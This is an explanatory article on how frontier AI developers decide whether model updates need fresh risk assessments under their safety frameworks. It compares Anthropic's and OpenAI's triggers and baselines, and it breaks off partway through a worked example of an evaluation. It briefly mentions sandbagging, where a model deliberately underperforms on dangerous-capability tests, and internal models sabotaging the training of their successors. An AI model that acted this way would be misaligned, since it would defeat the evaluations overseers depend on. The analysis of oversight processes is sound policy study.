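# Self-certification of minor updates under frontier developers' safety frameworks

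## Model updates and the safety frameworks that cover them

In the AI industry, a safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it finds and handles severe risks from its most capable models, such as help with building a biological weapon. These developers change their models many times a year, and the best-known frameworks do not call for a new risk assessment after every change. Under the frameworks of Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (ChatGPT and the GPT models) and Google DeepMind (Gemini), the developer decides which changes are small enough to go without one. Self-certification means making this decision without outside approval. A minor update is a change that the developer judges to fall below its own reassessment trigger, the condition that makes a new assessment necessary.

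### Frontier models and how they change

Google DeepMind uses the term "frontier models" for its most powerful foundation models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a law on the safety of such systems, defines both terms. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks. It is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations. This threshold is fixed, whereas a model can drop out of Google DeepMind's category when a better one arrives. California's count also includes any later training that the developer applies to an earlier model, so a retrained version of a frontier model is still a frontier model under the law, however small the retraining.

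Pre-training, the large initial run, sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Post-training follows and includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good answers. It shapes the model's behaviour and can add capabilities. OpenAI explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run.

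A checkpoint is a saved state of a model during or after training. A developer saves many checkpoints, tests some of them and releases one, so the version the testers examined can differ from the one the public gets.

Developers keep changing models after release. The most visible updates are point releases, successors with slightly higher version numbers, such as Claude Opus 4.8 after Opus 4.7. Developers also make distilled versions, which are smaller, cheaper models trained on the outputs of a larger one. Other updates leave the model's name unchanged. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a change to GPT-5.3 Instant on 16 March 2026 that cut down on teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…", and one to GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May that made its answers easier to read. In both cases OpenAI described the effect but not the method, so readers cannot tell how much retraining was involved.

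Some updates don't change a model's weights. In January 2026, OpenAI changed GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality by editing its system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a user's first message. The same month, it shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on a problem, and mistakenly also shortened the "Extended" setting for users who want more reasoning. It restored that setting on 4 February.

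New tools can matter more than any of this. Anthropic's *Release notes* for 23 March 2026 announce a preview in which Claude can open files, point and click on a subscriber's own computer. Anthropic launched no new model that day. Its *Claude Platform release notes* for 9 October announce a beta feature for developers that lets an agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools) write a program that runs many other agents in phases. A test of the model alone months earlier could not have covered what it can do with either addition.

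The purpose of a change is also an unreliable guide to its effects. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it. The update was meant to improve the length of the model's answers, but automated monitoring detected a rise in content flags. This was a much less serious problem than help with bioweapons, and OpenAI caught it quickly. But it caught the problem only after release, in an update whose stated purpose made it look minor.

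### What a safety framework contains

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. METR, a research organisation, had introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Most frameworks centre on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. METR found thresholds in nine of the twelve. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, for example, if it can meaningfully help a novice with a basic technical background create a known biological or chemical threat. The frameworks most often cover the dangers of biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

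Companies use evaluations to measure how close a model is to a threshold. In seven of the frameworks, the company commits to drawing out the model's full ability with careful prompting, tools and sometimes extra fine-tuning, because a weak test makes a model look safer than it is. The safeguards that follow are mainly security to prevent theft of the weights and measures, such as filters and monitoring, to prevent users from misusing the released model.

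A framework also needs somebody to read the results and make a decision. At OpenAI, for instance, an internal group of safety leaders makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides. The last element is a public safety document, usually called a system card, which the developer publishes with a release. Google calls its version a model card. OpenAI promised in April 2025 to keep publishing its findings with each frontier model release.

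METR also compared the frameworks' provisions on when to evaluate models, which bear on how updates are handled. It counted such provisions in nine of the twelve frameworks, all except those of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA. The wording is often loose. Amazon undertook to re-evaluate deployed models before "major updates that could meaningfully enhance underlying capabilities", and Amazon itself decides which updates meet that description. Microsoft also set an interval, with a check at least every six months for capability gains from fine-tuning and tools.

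Safety frameworks began as voluntary commitments. Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks. METR counts four more since. A 2025 California act now requires developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue to write a framework, publish it and comply with it. In the act, the Legislature found that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. Brookings describes the act as an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate commitments into public accountability that others can monitor and enforce. The act requires frameworks to cover thresholds, but it leaves their content largely to the developers, who set their own thresholds. The European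 Union imposes its own duties through the AI Act and its code of practice.

The companies revise their frameworks often. Anthropic issued eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them in 2026, and completely rewrote its framework in February 2026. Google DeepMind issued four versions between May 2024 and April 2026. METR's comparison therefore predates the current rules of both companies. An update and the model it replaces can also fall under different versions of the same framework, even when they are only weeks apart.

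### Two decisions in every update

For each update, the developer has to decide whether to assess the severe risks again and whether to publish anything about them. With smaller updates, a developer can easily do one without the other. People often conflate the two decisions because a big launch usually brings both new tests and a new system card.

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, its launch announcement compared the model with its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, on a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Neither model produced a working attack in any attempt, but Sonnet 5 had partial success slightly more often. Anthropic therefore turned on safeguards against dangerous cyber use by default, judged the overall cyber risk low, and published the details in a system card. Outsiders can see the basis for that judgment and dispute it.

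OpenAI published less safety information for o3-pro, a version of o3 that thinks for longer, which it released in June 2025. It reported that o3-pro consistently outscored o3 on academic tests, but referred readers to the o3 system card for safety details because the underlying model was the same. This reasoning has some merit, since the weights had not changed. But by OpenAI's own figures o3-pro was more capable than o3, and the framework's thresholds concern capability. The announcement does not make clear whether OpenAI ran any dangerous-capability tests on o3-pro.

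A developer can also test a new version, find nothing that matters and publish nothing. From outside, that looks the same as not testing. A developer may also have to publish a report without having run new tests. The California act requires a developer to publish a report when it deploys a "substantially modified" frontier model, and a large developer must include summaries of the risk assessments it conducted under its framework. The act does not prescribe which assessments those should be. As worded, it would still require a report from a developer whose framework called for no new tests, though there would be little new to summarise.

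### The pace of releases in 2026

Anthropic's two sets of release notes list twelve launch dates for new Claude models between early February and early November 2026. Opus, Sonnet and Haiku are the company's long-standing model lines, from large to small. Fable is a newer line at the top of the range. Mythos 5.2 has the same capabilities as Fable 5.2 but is available only to organisations that Anthropic has verified.

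| Date in 2026 | Model | Days since the last launch | Anthropic's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Opus 4.6 | – | Better coding skills |
| 17 February | Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | Full upgrade across coding, computer use and long-context reasoning |
| 16 April | Opus 4.7 | 58 | Better at complex, long-running coding; sharper vision |
| 28 May | Opus 4.8 | 42 | Improvements over Opus 4.7 in coding, agentic skills and reasoning |
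| 9 June | Fable 5 | 12 | A "Mythos-class" model made safe for general use |
| 30 June | Sonnet 5 | 21 | Substantial improvements over Sonnet 4.6 |
| 24 July | Opus 5 | 24 | Close to Fable 5 at half the price |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 39 | Most advanced models for coding and knowledge work |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 | 21 | Level with Fable 5.1 on most work; 40% cheaper to run than Opus 5 |
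| 28 September | Sonnet 5.5 | 6 | Faster, lower-cost complement to Opus 5.5 |
| 7 October | Haiku 5.5 | 9 | Most capable small model, for high-volume tasks |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 33 | For demanding reasoning and long-running agentic work |

The average gap between launches is about 25 days. It shortened modestly, from 29 days among the first six launches to about 22 among the last six. The pace was already high in late 2025, when Anthropic launched three models in the eight weeks from 29 September. The turnover within the Opus line is more striking, with customers going through five models between February and September.

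The version numbers are a poor guide to the size of each update. Haiku 5.5 replaced Haiku 4.5, which was almost a year old. Anthropic rated Opus 5.5 level on most work with Fable 5.1, its top general model from three weeks earlier, despite a version number typical of a minor update. OpenAI names its models differently. In GPT-5.6, the number marks the generation and the names Sol, Terra and Luna mark tiers of capability, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI upgrading ChatGPT and Codex with new GPT-5.6 models in limited release*. GPT-5.6 came two months after GPT-5.5. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had listed six new or updated models in the six weeks from 5 February, ranging from a flagship coding model to an update that changed a model's tone.

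Faster releases make self-certification matter more, partly because companies judge their own work more often. They also leave less time for testing. OpenAI cited the faster cadence as its reason for relying on a growing set of automated evaluations, with slower expert-led "deep dives" to check that the automated ones measure the right things. Anthropic had run into this problem earlier. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline in its own policy, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The extension matters more than the missed deadline because it lengthened the time between scheduled tests.

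If a company compares each release only with the one before it, each update can look minor even when the updates together have made the model far more capable than the last version the company examined in depth.

There is still a fair case for leaving the decision to the developer. It has the test results and knows what it changed, and a full assessment of every shift in tone would take experts away from the releases that need them. Frequent releases may also make each change smaller and easier to judge. However, the company deciding whether an update needs more scrutiny also wants to release it, and if it decides against more scrutiny, it may leave no written record for others to examine.

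### The order of the decision

The decision on a single update follows a rough order. The developer starts with its own trigger for an assessment, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each word differently. Staff apply it by measuring how far the update has moved from the baseline model, the earlier version used for comparison. A particular person or committee then accepts the result or asks for more. If the update needs an assessment, the developer must decide whether tests on an earlier checkpoint still hold for the shipped version, and when to publish the system card. State and European laws add their own triggers throughout this process, and these may not match the company's. Outsiders usually come last and work from whatever the developer has published by then.

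## How Anthropic decides whether a model needs a new risk analysis

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets out when a model needs a new risk analysis, and Anthropic has changed this test several times since 2023. Early versions used numerical thresholds. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced these with its own judgment of whether a new model is significantly more capable than earlier ones. It also began publishing Risk Reports every three to six months, which cover the risks of its models as a whole, so this judgment mainly determines what Anthropic has to publish between reports.

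| Version | In force from | What calls for a new analysis of a released model | Baseline for the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Three months since the last evaluations | – |
| 2.0 to 2.2 | October 2024 | A fourfold gain in effective compute, or six months of post-training gains | The last model to get a comprehensive assessment |
| 3.0 to 3.2 | February 2026 | Anthropic judges the model significantly more capable | Models in the most recent Risk Report |
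| 3.3 and 3.4 | May 2026 | Anthropic judges the model significantly more capable | All models whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed |

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. A separate rule covers models that only Anthropic's own staff use.

### Why Anthropic gave up the three-month interval

Anthropic lengthened the interval in October 2024 because it found that the three-month interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). This is plausible, since drawing out everything a model can do takes time. It also fits Anthropic's statement that running evaluations three days late in 2024 let its teams refine their techniques and get better results. But the company could also have kept the interval and put more people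 on testing.

Anthropic disclosed three other lapses at the same time. Its evaluators had replaced the policy's placeholder autonomy tasks without first amending the policy, though an ambiguous passage may have required an amendment. Some evaluations left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, the evaluations weren't designed to establish the sixfold buffer that the policy mentioned, which is a margin, measured in further scaling, between current models and a dangerous level of ability. Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk.

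The lapse involving the buffer matters most for minor updates, because skipping tests on a small update is safe only if the last full test left the model enough room to improve without reaching a threshold. Anthropic admitted that its techniques couldn't predict that margin with confidence, and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions. Version 2.0 replaced the sixfold requirement with informal estimates because Anthropic did not think the science of evaluations was mature enough to set a precise figure. The same revision doubled the time allowed between full tests, the gap that the numerical margin was meant to cover.

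### The version 2 test: "notably more capable"

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) sets out a process with two stages. Anthropic would first make a preliminary assessment of a new or existing model. The purpose was to find out whether it was "notably more capable" than the last model that had gone through a comprehensive assessment. A model met that description if it satisfied at least one of two conditions:

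- It performed notably better on automated tests in risk-relevant domains, which Anthropic defined as a gain of 4x or more in effective compute.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out its capabilities had accumulated.

A 4x gain means the model does as well on the relevant tasks as the baseline model would have with four times the training compute. If a model met neither condition, "no further testing is necessary". The Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of implementing the policy, could still order a comprehensive assessment.

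A model below the trigger did not need a comprehensive assessment, which involved a lot of work. Anthropic had to map the ways people might use the model to cause a catastrophe and test it for the skills they would need. It had to test versions without the safety training that could hide those skills, and allow for the fine-tuning and tools that a realistic attacker would have. It also had to forecast how far the model might improve before the next round of testing. Ideally, it would finish testing and reach a decision within about a month after a model met the trigger. If a model was just short of a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold gain until stronger protections were ready.

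This rule's best feature was its fixed baseline. However many lesser updates Anthropic released, it measured them all against the same model, so small gains added up until they reached the trigger.

The measurements were weaker because Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pre-training, on a weighted mix of datasets such as coding and science, while most of a point release's improvement may come from post-training. The six-month condition was meant to cover those gains. Anthropic had no metric for them and used calendar time instead, so six months of intensive reinforcement learning counted the same as six months with little post-training. It also described measuring effective compute as an open research question and said it might replace the concept.

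This rule applied to Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released in August 2025. The calendar condition could have required a comprehensive assessment only if the last one dated from about February 2025 or earlier. Otherwise, the requirement depended on whether the gain in effective compute had reached 4x. Outsiders could check the dates but had no practical way to check the compute figure.

### What Anthropic promises under version 3.4

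Anthropic dropped both conditions when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, its basic commitment is to produce a Risk Report every three to six months, covering every model that is publicly available on a chosen coverage date. For each model, the report must give the results of capability and behaviour evaluations, describe the safeguards, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic can analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping.

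Even if Anthropic decides that a minor update needs no analysis of its own, the update should appear in the next Risk Report, alone or in a group, so it can't go unexamined indefinitely. Version 3 of the policy compares well with version 2 in this respect, because version 2 also let a model go about six months before a comprehensive assessment.

However, a new model can wait about seven months for a Risk Report to cover it. Since a change Anthropic made in July, a report's coverage date can be up to 30 days before publication, so a model launched the day after that date could miss the report and wait up to six more months for the next. Under version 3.0, a report covered every model that was public when it appeared, so the longest wait was about six months. Anthropic said that it holds Risk Reports to a higher standard of thoroughness than system cards, and that the earlier cut-off makes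 this standard easier to meet without adding very recent changes at short notice. Accepting a longer wait for better reports is sensible, but at the 2026 pace of a launch about every 25 days, there would be about eight launches in seven months.

Between reports, Anthropic promises an off-cycle analysis if a model meets a condition that has two parts:

1. The model is one that Anthropic deploys publicly and determines to be "significantly more capable".
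2. The comparison is with all models for which Anthropic has already published an analysis of the relevant risks, whether in a Risk Report, a system card or another public document. The relevant risks are chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

If a model meets the condition, Anthropic publishes an analysis of the model's individual risks, including how its abilities and tendencies change earlier conclusions. The policy does not give a number for "significantly", name a test, or set a time limit after which gains count automatically.

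The comparison is with all the analysed models, so a new version of a smaller model can improve greatly on its predecessor without meeting the condition. Anthropic described Opus 5 as close to Fable 5, and Haiku 5.5 as its most capable small model. By those descriptions, neither was significantly more capable than the strongest model already out. This comparison makes sense because a weaker model adds little new danger when a stronger one is already on the market.

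The type of capability also matters. Version 3.4 of the policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, and it isn't clear that an update whose main gain was in hacking would call for an off-cycle analysis. Version 2.2 had no cyber threshold either, but in it Anthropic listed cyber operations as a capability that needed ongoing assessment and promised specialised tests before or after deployment. Anthropic does examine cyber risk in practice, as it did for Sonnet 5, but the off-cycle rule doesn't specifically require it.

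The triggers also differ in what they require, which was testing the model under version 2 and is publishing an analysis under version 3. Anthropic has promised to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations, and the next Risk Report must contain results for the new model. But no rule specifies which tests an individual update must undergo before release. Anthropic therefore runs any pre-release tests on a minor update out of habit or because of some other obligation.

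Anthropic makes this decision itself, but in its recommendations for the industry it says that third parties should probably determine which developers have to provide risk analyses and whether those analyses are adequate. It adds that a single analysis might cover a broad category of models, so that each release would not need a new one. An outside body might well exempt minor updates too, but the developer would no longer decide which updates qualify.

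### How the baseline moved in May 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has a simpler off-cycle rule. If Anthropic released a model that it judged significantly more capable than any covered in the most recent Risk Report, it would publish a discussion of how the new model affected that report's analysis. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), from April, keeps this wording for public models.

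Anthropic changed the rule in version 3.3, saying only that it had refined its approach to off-cycle updates. None of the changes it listed for version 3.4 concern the off-cycle rule, so the wording in version 3.4 almost certainly dates from May. A model can now become part of the baseline as soon as Anthropic publishes a system card that analyses the model's risks.

Suppose, on a made-up scale, that a Risk Report covers a model scoring 100 and that Anthropic regards a 20-point gain as significant. It then releases models at 110, 120 and 130, each with a system card that discusses the relevant risks. Under version 3.0, the models at 120 and 130 would meet the trigger. Under version 3.3, none would, because each is only 10 points above the last analysed model. Gains would therefore no longer add up between Risk Reports.

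The new rule isn't unreasonable. In the example, readers would have three system cards, including one about the latest model. The old rule could also require a new discussion of a model no stronger than one Anthropic had discussed a month earlier. Since system cards count as public analyses under the new rule, Anthropic can probably do what the trigger requires by writing a thorough one, which it might have done anyway.

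Under version 3.0, Anthropic had to explain how a much stronger model changed the conclusions of its Risk Report. Now it can base the comparison on system cards without referring back to the Risk Report, even though it says it holds system cards to a lower standard of thoroughness and coverage.

Another problem is that the wording lists the relevant risks with an "or". On a literal reading, a model joins the baseline once Anthropic has publicly analysed any one of those risks. An analysis of sabotage risk alone might then be enough to exempt a later model whose main advance was in biology. Anthropic may not intend this reading, and could rule it out by changing one word.

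The baseline also isn't limited to models that the public can use. It can include Mythos 5, even though Anthropic offers its Mythos models only to organisations it has verified. The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, deals mainly with Mythos 5 and a model identified only as "Model 2", and treats the others separately. As worded, the rule lets Anthropic compare a general release with either Mythos 5 or Model 2. Such a comparison may be fine for the risk that a model acts against its developer's wishes, but it is less helpful for weapons, where the danger depends heavily on who has access.

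### The 30-day rule for internal models

Models that only Anthropic's staff use can also be dangerous, for example by sabotaging the training of their successors. Under version 3.0, Anthropic therefore had 30 days from determining that an internal model belonged in its Risk Reports to publish a discussion of how the model changed the latest report. A model belonged there if it could pose significant risks beyond those of the public models. At a minimum, this included any model that Anthropic was using for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

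In April, Anthropic also changed the baseline for internal models from public models to those in a prior Risk Report, so one internal model could become part of the baseline for the next. Under version 3.4, an internal model triggers the 30-day rule only if its risks of misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of every model for which Anthropic has publicly analysed such risks. Chemical and biological weapons risks no longer count, which makes some sense because outsiders can't use the model. Using a model for autonomous research still brings it within the scope of the Risk Reports, but the 30-day rule no longer refers to that scope, so it's less clear whether such use is enough to trigger the rule.

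Anthropic has 30 days to publish from when it determines that a model meets the description, not from when staff begin to use it. The policy sets no deadline for that determination, so a slow decision would delay publication without breaking the rule.

Two things reduce the problem. The August Risk Report describes a review before internal deployment, so Anthropic looks at the risks before publication. In each Risk Report, Anthropic must also revisit its decisions to deploy covered internal models since the last report and discuss whether those decisions still appear reasonable. It has no matching duty to revisit public releases that it judged too small for an off-cycle analysis, though that would be the more useful check on minor updates.

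At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would require companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before they begin training new frontier models or using them internally, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. This goes well beyond the 30-day rule, but someone would still have to decide whether a retrained version of an existing model counts as a new frontier model.

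### Two point releases in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, under the last of the version 2 rules. If a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, those rules required the company to publish a case explaining how it had mitigated the risks of the model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but conceded that ruling out that a model had crossed it was increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

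Anthropic published a sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6 anyway, five days after the launch. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised such a report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. This commitment also depends on a judgment about what "clearly" means, but it compares every later model with Opus 4.5, so a series of small improvements would eventually require a report. That makes it a better design than the moving baseline Anthropic adopted three months later.

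In this case, Anthropic did more than its framework strictly required because it no longer fully trusted its own finding that the model fell below the threshold. Such a finding can be correct even when the evidence for it is thin. Two weeks later, in version 3.0 of the framework, Anthropic also made judgment the basis for deciding when a new analysis is needed.

Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, illustrates a different problem, that the most important judgment may not be about any released model. The threshold for automated research in version 3.4 includes a case in which Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities advance, and finds it plausible that much of the acceleration comes from automating research. Doubling means that one year brings as much progress as two years at the old rate, so a ninefold yearly gain would become an 81-fold gain.

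In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" (quoted in Zinner's 2026 newsletter article, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The next day, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its share offering to say that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company expects its research to go.

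The off-cycle rules don't clearly cover such a finding. They apply when Anthropic has deployed a model, publicly or internally, that stands out from those it has already analysed. A forecast about future models doesn't meet that description, even though it may matter more than any point release. It is also unclear whether the finding makes outside review compulsory. Anthropic must have an external reviewer examine a heavily redacted Risk Report if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold, but Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 doesn't. The next Risk Report is due by February 2027, six months after the August one, and in it Anthropic must discuss whether it believes it has crossed the threshold.

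## How OpenAI decides which updates its Preparedness Framework covers

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an update needs assessment if it has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold and OpenAI has no existing report on how it handles the resulting risks. Anthropic instead decides whether a release needs a new analysis by comparing it with models it has already analysed. A fixed threshold should catch a series of small gains better than a moving baseline does. However, OpenAI must judge what is plausible before it runs the tests, and since April 2025 the framework has contained no number or interval that requires it to check.

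### The doubling rule of 2023

The first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), committed OpenAI to running its evaluations "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change" before, during and after training. It always required a new round after a more than 2x increase in effective compute or a major algorithmic breakthrough. Version 2 of Anthropic's policy, which came ten months later, set its compute trigger at 4x.

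OpenAI did not specify what it would measure the doubling from. If each of several updates multiplied effective compute by 1.5, the second would bring the total to 2.25x and require new tests if OpenAI counted from the last model it had tested, but no update would require them if it counted from the previous release. OpenAI probably meant to count from the last test. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, quotes the company as promising to test "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs", and within a single run the natural starting point is the previous test. A summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, likewise treats the doubling as a minimum frequency for testing.

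Under the beta version, the Preparedness team, which ran the evaluations, would also report to OpenAI's leaders and board every month. The team kept a scorecard that rated the risk in each category as Low, Medium, High or Critical. Leaders could change the reporting schedule. Monthly reports are useful because they come due even when nobody has noticed that an update matters, which the rest of the system depends on.

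OpenAI also promised to test more than the model it planned to release. It would evaluate base models with carefully written prompts, and versions it had fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse, with no safeguards in place. A version trained for weapons work, for example, shows roughly how far a determined attacker could get by training the model further.

### What OpenAI changed in April 2025

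Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, weakened the case for the doubling rule. A rule triggered by a doubling of training isn't much use if, as OpenAI had found, models can improve without a major new training run. Effective compute is meant to account for better methods too, but someone has to estimate how much they contribute. The rule's other condition, a major breakthrough, fits a single discovery better than a steady run of modest improvements.

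OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, relies on automated tests, called scalable evaluations, that OpenAI can run often. Experts still check them with deep dives. This is a reasonable response to a faster release schedule. If OpenAI runs a suite of tests on every model the framework covers, it doesn't need to measure compute to decide when to test.

OpenAI needs a good rule for deciding which models the framework covers, and it has removed several safeguards that would have limited the damage from a bad one. Version 2 has no doubling rule, no monthly report and no general promise to test versions fine-tuned for misuse. The change log lists twelve key changes, including a lower priority for safety drills, but not these three removals. The closest entry is a promise of "more detail" on how OpenAI draws out a model's abilities, which is accurate but doesn't disclose that OpenAI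 narrowed a commitment.

The most important change concerns fine-tuning. Version 2 calls for tests on a variant of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons, using the best available scaffolds (the tools and prompts around the model). These tests measure what the model can already do, but not what it could learn from extra training on a dangerous task. OpenAI now matches its tests to the access it expects attackers to have, and gives the release of a model's weights as an example of when it would fine-tune the model for testing.

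There is a good argument for this narrower rule. People who can reach a model only through ChatGPT can't retrain it, so results from a fine-tuned version would overstate what they could do. Fine-tuning a separate version for each kind of misuse also takes a lot of work, and OpenAI would have to repeat it for every update. But anyone who stole the weights could fine-tune them. Testing a fine-tuned version also gives a company some warning of what the next round of post-training might add, which is especially useful if it plans to skip full tests on the next few updates. Even if OpenAI was right to narrow the commitment, it should have listed the change.

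OpenAI also removed the Low and Medium ratings because, it said, they had played no part in how it ran the framework. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary, concedes that every decent model would now rate at least Medium, but argues that the lower ratings had helped people think about how models compared. Their loss matters more for updates than for big launches, because a model can gain a lot of ability while staying below High, and under version 2 its rating wouldn't change.

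Another commentator, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new structure more sensible and welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But the commentator concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI had not specified how confident it must be in its safeguards.

### What counts as a covered deployment

OpenAI uses the term "covered deployment" for a release or change to which the framework applies. An update is covered if it has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement, and no existing Safeguards Report addresses the risks at that threshold. A Safeguards Report is an internal document that describes how a model could cause severe harm, what protections OpenAI has against each possibility, and how well those protections work.

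OpenAI gives four examples of covered deployments:

- Every frontier model that it plans to release externally, such as o1 or o3.
- Any agentic system that substantially advances the frontier of capability, including significant agents that only its staff use.
- A significant change in how it deploys an existing model, if the model's reports no longer reasonably apply.
- An incremental update or distilled model with an "unexpectedly significant" increase in capability.

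The wording on incremental updates is circular, because an increase in a dangerous capability triggers the tests, but OpenAI can't be sure there has been an increase without testing. In practice, the first sign of an increase would probably come from ordinary benchmarks of coding, mathematics or science. These are a fair guide when abilities rise together, but a poor guide to gains in narrow skills they don't measure, such as troubleshooting laboratory work.

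The word "unexpectedly" could also exclude planned gains. If OpenAI sets out to make a model much better at finding software flaws and succeeds, the increase isn't unexpected. The update might still count as a frontier model, though the framework gives examples of frontier models without defining the term. It should also count under the general definition if it might reach a threshold. OpenAI probably didn't mean to exempt large planned gains, but staff in a hurry could read the example literally.

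A footnote covers models that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantizes from a parent model that it has found to be below High. Quantizing means storing the weights less precisely so that the model is cheaper to run. These derived models will "ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless OpenAI has reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. This default is sensible for quantizing, which isn't meant to add ability, but less so for fine-tuning, which developers often use to add it.

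Once the parent model has crossed High, OpenAI can't use the footnote to exclude an update, but it may be able to use the Safeguards Report instead. If the report already addresses the risks of a High model, an update that remains at High may present no unaddressed risk, and OpenAI can argue that the framework doesn't cover it. OpenAI expects to reuse safeguards and says that most deployments may need few new ones. An update can therefore avoid coverage either because its parent was too weak to be dangerous or because OpenAI has already prepared for a dangerous parent. Going by OpenAI's examples, the framework would cover the same release if OpenAI called it a new frontier model.

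The provision on deployment conditions is the best part of the rule. Under it, the framework can cover letting customers fine-tune a model, releasing its weights or adding significant new features. These changes don't require a new model, so Anthropic's off-cycle rule, which applies to more capable models, doesn't clearly cover them. Under OpenAI's rule, a feature that let an existing model operate a user's computer could require new tests even if the weights stayed the same. The same reasoning should apply to access. If a Safeguards Report relies on limiting a model to trusted customers, OpenAI can't keep relying on that report after opening the model to everyone.

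The framework can be hard to apply to cases like o3-pro, a version of o3 that thinks for longer. OpenAI relied on o3's system card for o3-pro. The framework calls for tests at the highest-capability tier of settings. If OpenAI had tested o3 with as much thinking time as o3-pro would get, the old results were adequate. If not, o3-pro was running at a stronger setting than the tests had used, and OpenAI was wrong to rely on them.

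The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of safety leaders, decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear. This works only if the staff making the update recognise that the case is unclear and refer it to the group.

Evaluation results can also become unreliable over time. OpenAI treats the abilities found in any one-time attempt to draw them out as a lower bound on what users may achieve, because scaffolds and techniques keep improving. By that reasoning, a model can become more dangerous without any update. OpenAI promises to watch for better techniques and reassess its evaluations as needed but, unlike Microsoft, sets no interval for doing so.

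### How a covered update goes through the tests

Before deployment, OpenAI runs its full suite of scalable evaluations on every covered model. These tests measure proxies for dangerous capabilities. For example, nobody can safely test whether a novice could build a biological weapon with a model's help, so OpenAI tests whether the model can provide the critical information for each stage of the process, including how to troubleshoot laboratory work. For each test, OpenAI sets an indicative threshold in advance, which is a score suggesting that the model may have reached High or Critical capability.

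Setting the threshold score in advance makes it harder for OpenAI to change it after an inconvenient result. But OpenAI judges all the evidence, including how robust the tests were, rather than relying on the score alone. That discretion is useful when a test is faulty, but it could also let OpenAI explain away a bad score.

Deep dives take more time and usually involve people. Experts may try to get dangerous help from the model, outside organisations may evaluate it, or researchers may run a study in a biology laboratory. Deep dives need to happen regularly, because a proxy that worked for one generation of models may not work for the next. OpenAI described them as periodic when it explained the revision, but its procedure sets no schedule and calls for a deep dive when the Safety Advisory Group needs more evidence.

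Automated tests also rely on the model doing its best. OpenAI lists sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it would in real use, as an area for more research. If OpenAI finds sandbagging, it plans to use methods that overcome the problem or to assume a cautious upper bound on the model's ability. For a small update, an unusually low score may therefore need as much attention as a high one.

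Suppose OpenAI retrains a mid-range model to handle longer coding tasks. It had previously found the model to be below High in every category. On a hypothetical hacking test, the indicative threshold for High is 50%, and the model scored 30% before retraining.

1. Staff decide whether the framework covers the update. They fine-tuned it from a model below High, and its coding scores rose about as much as they had planned. By the footnote's default, they could stop here.
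2. A colleague points out that better coding may mean better hacking. The case is now unclear, so it goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which decides that the framework covers the update.
3. Staff run the whole suite, including the biology tests, on a version that rarely refuses. The hacking score is 44%.
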